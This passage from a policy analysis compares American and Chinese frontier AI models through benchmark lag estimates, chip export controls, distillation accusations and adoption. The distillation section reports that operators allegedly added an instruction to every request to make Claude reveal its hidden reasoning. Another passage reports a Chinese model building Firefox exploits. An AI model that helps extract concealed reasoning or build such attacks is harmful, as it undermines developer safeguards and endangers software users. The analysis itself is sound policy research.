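| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by September 1, 2026 | | Over 5.9 |

These times are longer than most backward-looking gaps because a new Chinese model usually scores well above the American model it has just overtaken. They also leave out the large uncertainty in each score. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the top American score takes about four months to rise that much.

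### The main estimates

Epoch found that every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The widest gap was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. That was still well under the two or three years that Chinese researchers had estimated in 2023.

Several estimates measure the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers do not release the parameters. These estimates are relevant to the national lead because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the gap at four months on average for January to May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) examined when a public American model first matched the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, a scale made by the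 testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as another estimate from item response theory.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, measured the gap in September 2026 by the length of the tasks that models can complete. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute. Epoch found a longer gap for cybersecurity alone in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarizes the best-known figure, which comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and isn't in months.

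| Estimate | Period | Chinese or open-weight side | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by country | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese model each day | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, via Caixin Global | March 2026 | Dola-Seed-2.0 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, open against closed | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months on average |
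| AI Security Institute, via NDTV | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch on cybersecurity, via Tom's Hardware | October 2026 | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

### Why 2.7% is not near-parity

Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, had about 39 fewer. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, so a 39-point gap means users prefer the higher-rated model with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%.

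The percentage means little because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 56% preference also doesn't measure how long the weaker model's developer needs to catch up. Estimating that requires knowing how fast the top rating climbs. Caixin's summary puts the leading American model at about 1,406 in February 2025, so the top rating rose by about 97 points in 13 months. At that pace, a 39-point gap equals about five months of progress. This conversion is crude because the mix of voters and questions changes over time, but it puts Stanford's "near-parity" in the same range as the other estimates.

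### One gap, four months or seven

According to Epoch's analysis of open and closed models, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the best closed one from January to May 2026. At 14 points a year, closing that gap would take 6.9 months, but Epoch itself puts the gap at four months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's definition of catching up. Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model beats it in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model that is probably worse can still qualify. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap grows from four months to six. The remaining month of the difference probably comes from using a straight line for progress that happens in jumps.

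Four months is a reasonable estimate of how recent an American model could be and still be no better than the open one. For a government that wants to know how long it has before a rival can do what American models do today, six or seven months is a closer estimate.

The lead can also grow in points while it holds steady or even shrinks in months. Before models learned to reason at length before answering, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. At today's pace, the same lag means a gap of about 8 points.

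### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek reported scores in April 2026 that put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. A week later CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspected that CAISI had a political agenda and pointed out that Artificial Analysis' main index showed a roughly steady gap between the countries, while CAISI showed a widening one. V4 Pro scored 52 on that index and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

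CAISI's own results show where the disagreement lies. It used nine benchmarks, and on six of them V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, including both in science and all three in mathematics. The gap opened up on the other three:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
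| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |

CAISI built the first two of these itself, and PortBench isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat that test. CAISI also ran only part of the cybersecurity benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

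The Decoder's only evidence of bias was CAISI's result itself, which Epoch's index supports. The index is produced outside the government and gives V4 Pro 149.2, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 and 156.5 for GPT-5.4.

CAISI's eight-month figure is sound for DeepSeek but probably too high for China as a whole. CAISI called DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch scores Kimi K2.6 higher, at 151.0. The first American model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, five months before Kimi K2.6. By the same rule, V4 Pro trailed by eight and a half months. The two Chinese models' scores differ by less than two points, but their lags differ by more than three months because the top American score barely rose between August and November 2025.

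### Kimi K3 and the lead that vanished for a week

Moonshot, a Beijing startup with about 300 employees, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. Arena's users ranked it first for front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see), ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone" and contrasted the launch with CAISI's eight-month figure, but CAISI had measured another company's model on different tests. David Sacks cited the launch as an argument against regulation.

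scaling01 replied within days, after going through the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published, and found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot had chosen those tests, and none of them covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, where the catastrophic risks lie. scaling01 also found that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

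scaling01 preferred the ECI because the staff at Artificial Analysis pick the weights for their index by hand, and in July more than half the weight fell on agentic tasks and short coding problems. That makes the index a fair guide to everyday usefulness and a weaker one to general capability. Epoch's later score for Kimi K3, 157.3, is almost two points above the preliminary one but still below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released 4.4 months before Kimi K3.

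Other observers reached similar estimates without an index. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and noted that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, found in coding sessions that Kimi K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, which would put the gap at roughly three and a half to six and a half months. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, though Ball's assessment of the model was more favorable than thezvi's.

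Some of the shock came from timing. A backward-looking gap is shortest on the day a Chinese model appears, then grows by a day every day until the next one. The headlines were based on launch-day comparisons, so they showed the gap at its smallest. The American lead had not gone, but people had also been wrong to rely on a lead of eight months or more.

### How three points became eighteen

The size of a gap in points depends heavily on who writes the test. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and it came fourth on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 55 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which dropped three benchmarks, added two and revised three others. For the first time, most of the index (60%) came from tests whose questions or answers are private. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46 and Claude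 Opus 5.5 led with 58. Although the models hadn't changed, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12.

New American models then widened the gap. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Fable 5.2 reaches 65 only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it ties with its American rivals at 62, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That is still 15 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

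The change was much smaller when measured in months. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The entire increase comes from the 29 days that passed between those dates. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers train their models to pass well-known tests, though the jump from 3 points to 12 does not prove it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 on public ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes one way this can happen. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practice on. The companies that follow, often Chinese, buy the same environments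 later at a steep discount. Some of these environments closely resemble the tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

But the new tests also measure different things. Version 5 gives more weight to long scientific tasks, and American models may be better at those. If Chinese developers tune their models to public tests, estimates based on those tests have understated the lead all along. But if American models are ahead mainly on certain kinds of work, no single number describes the lead, and it makes sense to use the gap in the capability a rule is meant to control.

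That suggests the longer estimates are more relevant to the risks in the state laws and the federal bills. Cybersecurity is the only dangerous capability with its own published gap, which is six to seven months, about twice Raschka's general figure. This is consistent with CAISI's April results, in which cybersecurity was among DeepSeek's weakest subjects. These estimates include no separate figure for biological weapons.

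### Is the gap closing?

The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026, a clear narrowing. Mozilla calculated that the length of task an open model can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would soon overtake closed ones. But Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

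Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models moved the other way, from three months in its October 2025 analysis to four in 2026. scaling01's trend lines illustrate how little such projections can be relied on. They showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in July, but never on the ECI. Artificial Analysis replaced its index three months later.

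The catch-up times in the first table fell from nine months for o3 to six or seven for models from late 2025, but GPT-5.4 Pro had gone almost six months without a match when the data ended. The lead probably shrank between 2024 and mid-2026, but it is not yet clear whether it is still shrinking. Tom's Hardware expects it to grow to as much as nine months as Chinese companies find it harder to get chips and use distillation, a prediction based on supply rather than on measurements of models.

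### What public benchmarks leave out

All of these estimates use models that outsiders can test, but the most capable models are often still available only inside the companies. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced it in April for a limited group, and on June 9 released Fable 5, which scaling01 believes to be a slightly weaker relative, to the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, was available by late October. China therefore caught up in under five months if we count from Fable 5's public release, or about eight if we count from the day Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview.

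Fable 5 stands in for Mythos Preview in that comparison. scaling01 also warns that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic announced. Even so, China was faster than scaling01 had expected. In July, the central forecasts for a Chinese model at Mythos Preview's level ranged from late December 2026 to March 2027.

OpenAI's private lead is harder to express in months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes figures OpenAI published in the autumn for how well its models predict text they haven't seen. The figures show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to OpenAI's next internal model. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. But if American companies hold theirs back for longer, the public gap understates the American lead, and a rule that only delays releases would shrink the public gap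 without changing the private one. scaling01 suspects that a similar effect explains part of Kimi K3's apparent success, because American companies were unsure in July what the government would let them release.

Open-weight models are also only an approximation of Chinese ones. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the weights. The model was on sale by October 27, when it was at most 56 days behind. Raschka uses the date the weights were released and gets 64 days. Alibaba offers its largest Qwen 4 model only as a hosted service, so a comparison of open models misses it. American companies release open weights too. The best of their open models, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in early December, but that lag doesn't measure the American lead over China.

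Cost matters because a country's strength in AI depends on how many copies of a model it can afford to run, which benchmark scores don't measure, as well as on how good the model is. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. That advantage has shrunk with the larger Chinese models. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, not far below GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04, because it generates a lot of text before answering. Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 requires at least 64 specialized chips.

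A gap in months also doesn't show whether the follower's model is already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which China's GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. Epoch estimates that the model was at least six months behind the American frontier in cybersecurity.

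## What keeps the lead or erodes it

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might overtake them within months. But Chinese developers might slow down too, because they use American chips and learn from American models. Benchmarks can't show which is more likely, but trade records, export licenses and companies' reports of misuse give some evidence, mostly about chips.

### Who has the chips

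Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much AI computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The projection comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) by Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the performance of the chips on each company's public roadmap by the number he expected the company to make. The 4% is his high case for Huawei, which assumes two million chips in 2026. Under his central assumption of one million, the figure is below 3%.

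Epoch AI reached almost the same share by estimating how much memory Huawei can obtain for its chips. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is 3.8% of Nvidia's total, and the top of Epoch's range is 6%. Both estimates use Huawei's stated chip performance, so they probably overstate Huawei's share, because its software gets less out of each chip than Nvidia's does.

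The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips this year, but only about 240,000 would use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total would use a slower substitute, and the rest would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch assumes that the stockpile runs out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

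Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's doesn't measure the gap in computing power between China and the United States. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, and Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's installed capacity at two-thirds or less. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they import, smuggle or rent abroad. Anthropic cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls, which is a large advantage but well short of 25 to one.

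Even an elevenfold advantage is hard to reconcile with a lead of only months. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers make up for scarce chips with talent, evasion of the export controls and distillation. If so, a good part of their progress depends on access that the American government or American companies could cut off.

### Two years of changing controls

Since October 2022, the United States has banned exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. In December 2025, President Trump made an exception for the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best Nvidia chip then legally sold in China. According to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), he said the sales would keep American companies ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, and the government would take a 25% fee. McGuire calculated that three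 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Companies asked for licenses to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips to China. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 has about as much processing power as an H100, so the approved chips would have roughly matched Huawei's output for 2026. But none had shipped by May, as Lau and colleagues note, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that very few had.

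Sales picked up after that. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Beijing restricts these imports to push Chinese companies to use domestic processors. Because Beijing can block chips that the United States has licensed, the number of licenses is a poor measure of how much computing power China gained.

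Other chips reach Chinese developers illegally. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, write that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, until November 23, 2026. By then the Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset.

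Chinese companies could also rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. After Washington tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centers there sold computing time to China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Commerce Department now says its 2023 rules already prohibited this, which will surprise many of the companies involved.

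A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removes the ambiguity. Exporters need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their operator later starts renting them to such a company. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, so the rule covers any serious training run but doesn't cover small rentals. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission. The department will decide case by case, and how much the rule slows China will depend on those decisions.

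### Reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but was behind schedule late that month. The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Moonshot is more exposed because it rents most of its training compute abroad. If it lost all of that compute, another source said, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

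The new rule can't explain Zhipu's delay in November, since it had been in force for only days. The source attributed part of that delay to better safeguards against distillation. The article's claims about the rule are all forecasts. Its sources are anonymous, and Chinese companies have reason to advertise the damage if they hope for licenses, or to hide it if they want to reassure investors. That same week, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said it performs like models about three times its size or more.

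Losing rented chips would hurt some Chinese developers more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese alternatives. But DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Triolo expects to learn in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

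### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they erode the lead, because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and customers it needs to improve. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion piece from August 2025, makes this argument using Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Washington put the company under strict sanctions that January, and six months later it released a strong model that needed only eight Nvidia H20 chips to run. Training takes far more chips, and the H20s are themselves American, so the example is weak evidence about whether China can do without American hardware.

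McGuire replies that Huawei is falling further behind. By Huawei's own roadmap, its 2026 chips are less powerful than the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025. One likely reason is that the 910C contained foreign parts. A teardown cited by Epoch found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, made the same point to the administration when it approved the H200 sales, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Anthropic adds that Beijing was spending heavily on chipmaking years before the controls existed.

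The H200 episode also weakens the critics' case. Washington offered to sell the chips, but Beijing kept many of them out to protect demand for Chinese ones. Beijing evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not America sells, so looser controls would do less to hold Huawei back than Trump hoped.

The controls may still have this effect, and it may take years to appear. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told VOA that he expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen soon, but that the move to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. The overall gap stays wide because Epoch also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte as Huawei does by then, up from three. In Epoch's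 projections, Huawei doesn't catch up before 2030. The chip advantage therefore looks like a safe basis for a rule that slows American developers in the next two or three years, but it is a weaker basis for policies meant to last into the 2030s.

### What Chinese developers learn from American ones

Chips are only half of Anthropic's explanation. The other half is that Chinese developers copy what American developers have already worked out.

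Published research is the oldest channel and the hardest to measure, because nobody records who learned what from a paper. Open weights from American companies probably help the leading Chinese developers less than they once did, since the best Chinese open models are now ahead of the best American ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, leaves better records because it requires sending the stronger model huge numbers of questions. The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI try to hide.

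In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of doing this to its model Claude through fraudulent accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the counts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
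| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba's operators allegedly added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, and Moonshot allegedly passed off the replies as its own model's. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude as a research assistant, to build training infrastructure and study model designs. Such help speeds up research even if nobody trains a model on Claude's answers.

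Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency also accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3 and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. The House Committee on Homeland Security summarized his statement more cautiously, writing that Moonshot "may have operated a covert platform" for distillation.

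Moonshot says original changes to its architecture improved Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry says the American government's accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for laws against distillation, and only it can see its logs. But its account is specific and consistent with the government's alert, so large-scale distillation probably took place. How much it helped is much less clear, because the number of questions the companies asked doesn't show how much their models improved as a result. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* notes that some experts doubt distillation alone can explain how fast Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek have improved.

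Kimi K3's test scores offer indirect evidence about whether it was trained on Claude's answers. British and American government testers found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on browser software, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is because Claude's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general knowledge and programming but little about attacks. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that is simply weaker on the hardest tasks. Anthropic released Fable to the public only five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Fable's answers could have improved the last stage of Kimi K3's training, but it is hard to see how they could account for most of it.

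These accusations concern answers and chips. Stealing a model's weights would be more serious, because the thief would get the whole model at once, perhaps before its developer had released it.

### Would China slow down too?

A follower that learns from the leader will probably slow down when the leader does. In 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, called distillation a "silver lining" because it showed that Chinese AI "remains reliant on our innovations" (Hendrix and Lennett 2025, *Transcript*).

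The most direct evidence comes from the same Reuters story. As Anthropic and OpenAI made their models' answers harder to collect, work at Zhipu and Moonshot reportedly slowed, and Moonshot turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. This looks like a small natural experiment in which a lagging company loses access to a leading model's answers and falls behind schedule. But the story relies on a few anonymous accounts, and Zhipu's delay had lasted only weeks when it was published.

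A halt in American training would also affect China differently from a loss of access to American models. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling their current ones, China could keep learning from those and would slow down only gradually, as in Li Gan's model of a halt.

A rule that delays releases could have a quicker effect. Distillation requires a model that outsiders can query. If a finished model waits three months for approval, Chinese developers go three months without its answers, while the effective delay for the American developer can be much shorter. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on distillation, such a rule might slow China more than the United States and so widen the lead. Nobody has tested this, and the advantage would disappear if Chinese developers gained access to the models before release. Still, a delay before release may be safer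 for the lead than an equally long delay before training.

Supporters of regulation often argue both that Washington should crack down on distillation to lengthen the lead and that an American slowdown would slow China as well. These arguments are in tension. The better the crackdown works, the less Chinese progress depends on American progress, so the less an American slowdown would slow China.

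On this evidence, a long American slowdown would very likely delay China too, but the records don't support any particular figure for how much of the delay China would share. Exchange counts and missed release dates also can't confirm Gan's figure of 81% for the share of China's initial progress that comes from American knowledge.

### "But China"

Chinese models trail on every broad measure of capability, yet many people in Washington talk as if China were about to win. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, examined why in an essay for ChinaTalk in December 2026. She thinks people combine the gap between models with six other supposed Chinese advantages, then use the combination to argue against any American rule. Three of the six are inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data.

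Some prominent AI researchers have left the United States for China, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, but Qian's broader figures suggest that most Chinese-origin researchers stay. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and their researchers have less room to experiment because they lack computing power.

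China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less per person. The per-person figure doesn't matter here, because a data center needs spare power at its own location. Her better argument is that electricity can't replace missing chips. Plentiful power can help China run less efficient chips, but a slowdown in America wouldn't give China more of them.

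China's huge population and state surveillance do not necessarily give it more training data. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, uses largely the same internet in China and the United States, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Much of China's material is in apps such as WeChat that block outside collection. Improvements also come increasingly from post-training, which needs specialized tasks and expert examples. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026. The industry that produces these tasks and examples is much less developed in China.

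McGuire partly disagrees. He believes China equals or surpasses the United States in talent, data and electricity. But he too concludes that a lack of computing power holds China back, so the dispute matters little during a short slowdown. It would matter more if China solved its chip problem.

Qian's larger complaint is that nobody says how big a lead would be enough. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far, no one had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is "the larger, the better," and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Anthropic does name a goal, a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it believes is possible by 2028, but it doesn't say that regulation should wait until then.

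Qian attributes the missing threshold to anxiety about losing. That is hard to test, and a lead of several months is short enough to worry even people who read the benchmarks correctly. A simpler explanation is that no one can say how large a lead is enough without naming a specific rule. A three-month lead is ample for an incident-reporting law but far too short for a two-year pause. It is reasonable to ask anyone who opposes a specific rule because of China how much delay they expect it to cause and what lead would change their mind.

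### If adoption matters more than capability

A country could have the best models and still lose influence if everyone uses another country's. Anthropic considers capability the most important part of the competition, but accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster and selling them more cheaply abroad.

American companies already use Chinese AI models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models in the American economy. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The companies told the committees that they choose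 models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the unit of text by which providers charge.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's finding that in August, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that this may understate the use of open models, because companies can also run them on their own machines. It may also overstate their use, because people who use a service for switching between models are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with a contract for Claude. Anthropic says that large companies still adopt Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones.

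The report is weaker on why this is dangerous. Uren finds its account of the security risks "a bit handwavy," because it warns of problems that ordinary tests might miss, which is true of any AI system. The committees also worry about long-term dependence on China. American companies would depend on it for future versions, since Beijing can't switch off a model they have already downloaded. Cursor told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Other companies may find that harder, because Cursor's owner, SpaceX, develops its own models.

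If adoption matters most, the China objection applies to different rules. A delay of a few weeks in training matters little to a company that chooses a model on price. A rule that makes American models much more expensive, or keeps them off the market for long, could send customers to Chinese ones. Chip controls do little to prevent that, because an American company can run a Chinese model on American hardware.

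The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. They also want to start a national program for American open-weight models. Developers in the program would get "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, which amounts to legal distillation. Chinese developers could download the resulting models like anyone else. The program might win back customers, but it would give away some of the knowledge that the crackdown on distillation is meant to protect.

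## What earlier regulation did to innovation

Chips and distillation affect how much of an American delay China would share. Whether rules cause much delay in the first place is a separate question, and people who expect a large one often point to Europe. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the European Union that it was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had held back its technology, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). European companies do trail American ones, making up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, compared with 73% for American companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, gives these figures in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) but denies that regulation explains them.

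Strict rules and a weak industry can occur together without one causing the other, so economists have looked for cases where a rule applies to some companies but not to similar ones, or takes effect on a known date.

### A French rule that starts at 50 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to measure how such rules affect invention. Companies with 49 and 51 employees are usually much alike, so a sudden change in behavior at 50 is probably due to the rules.

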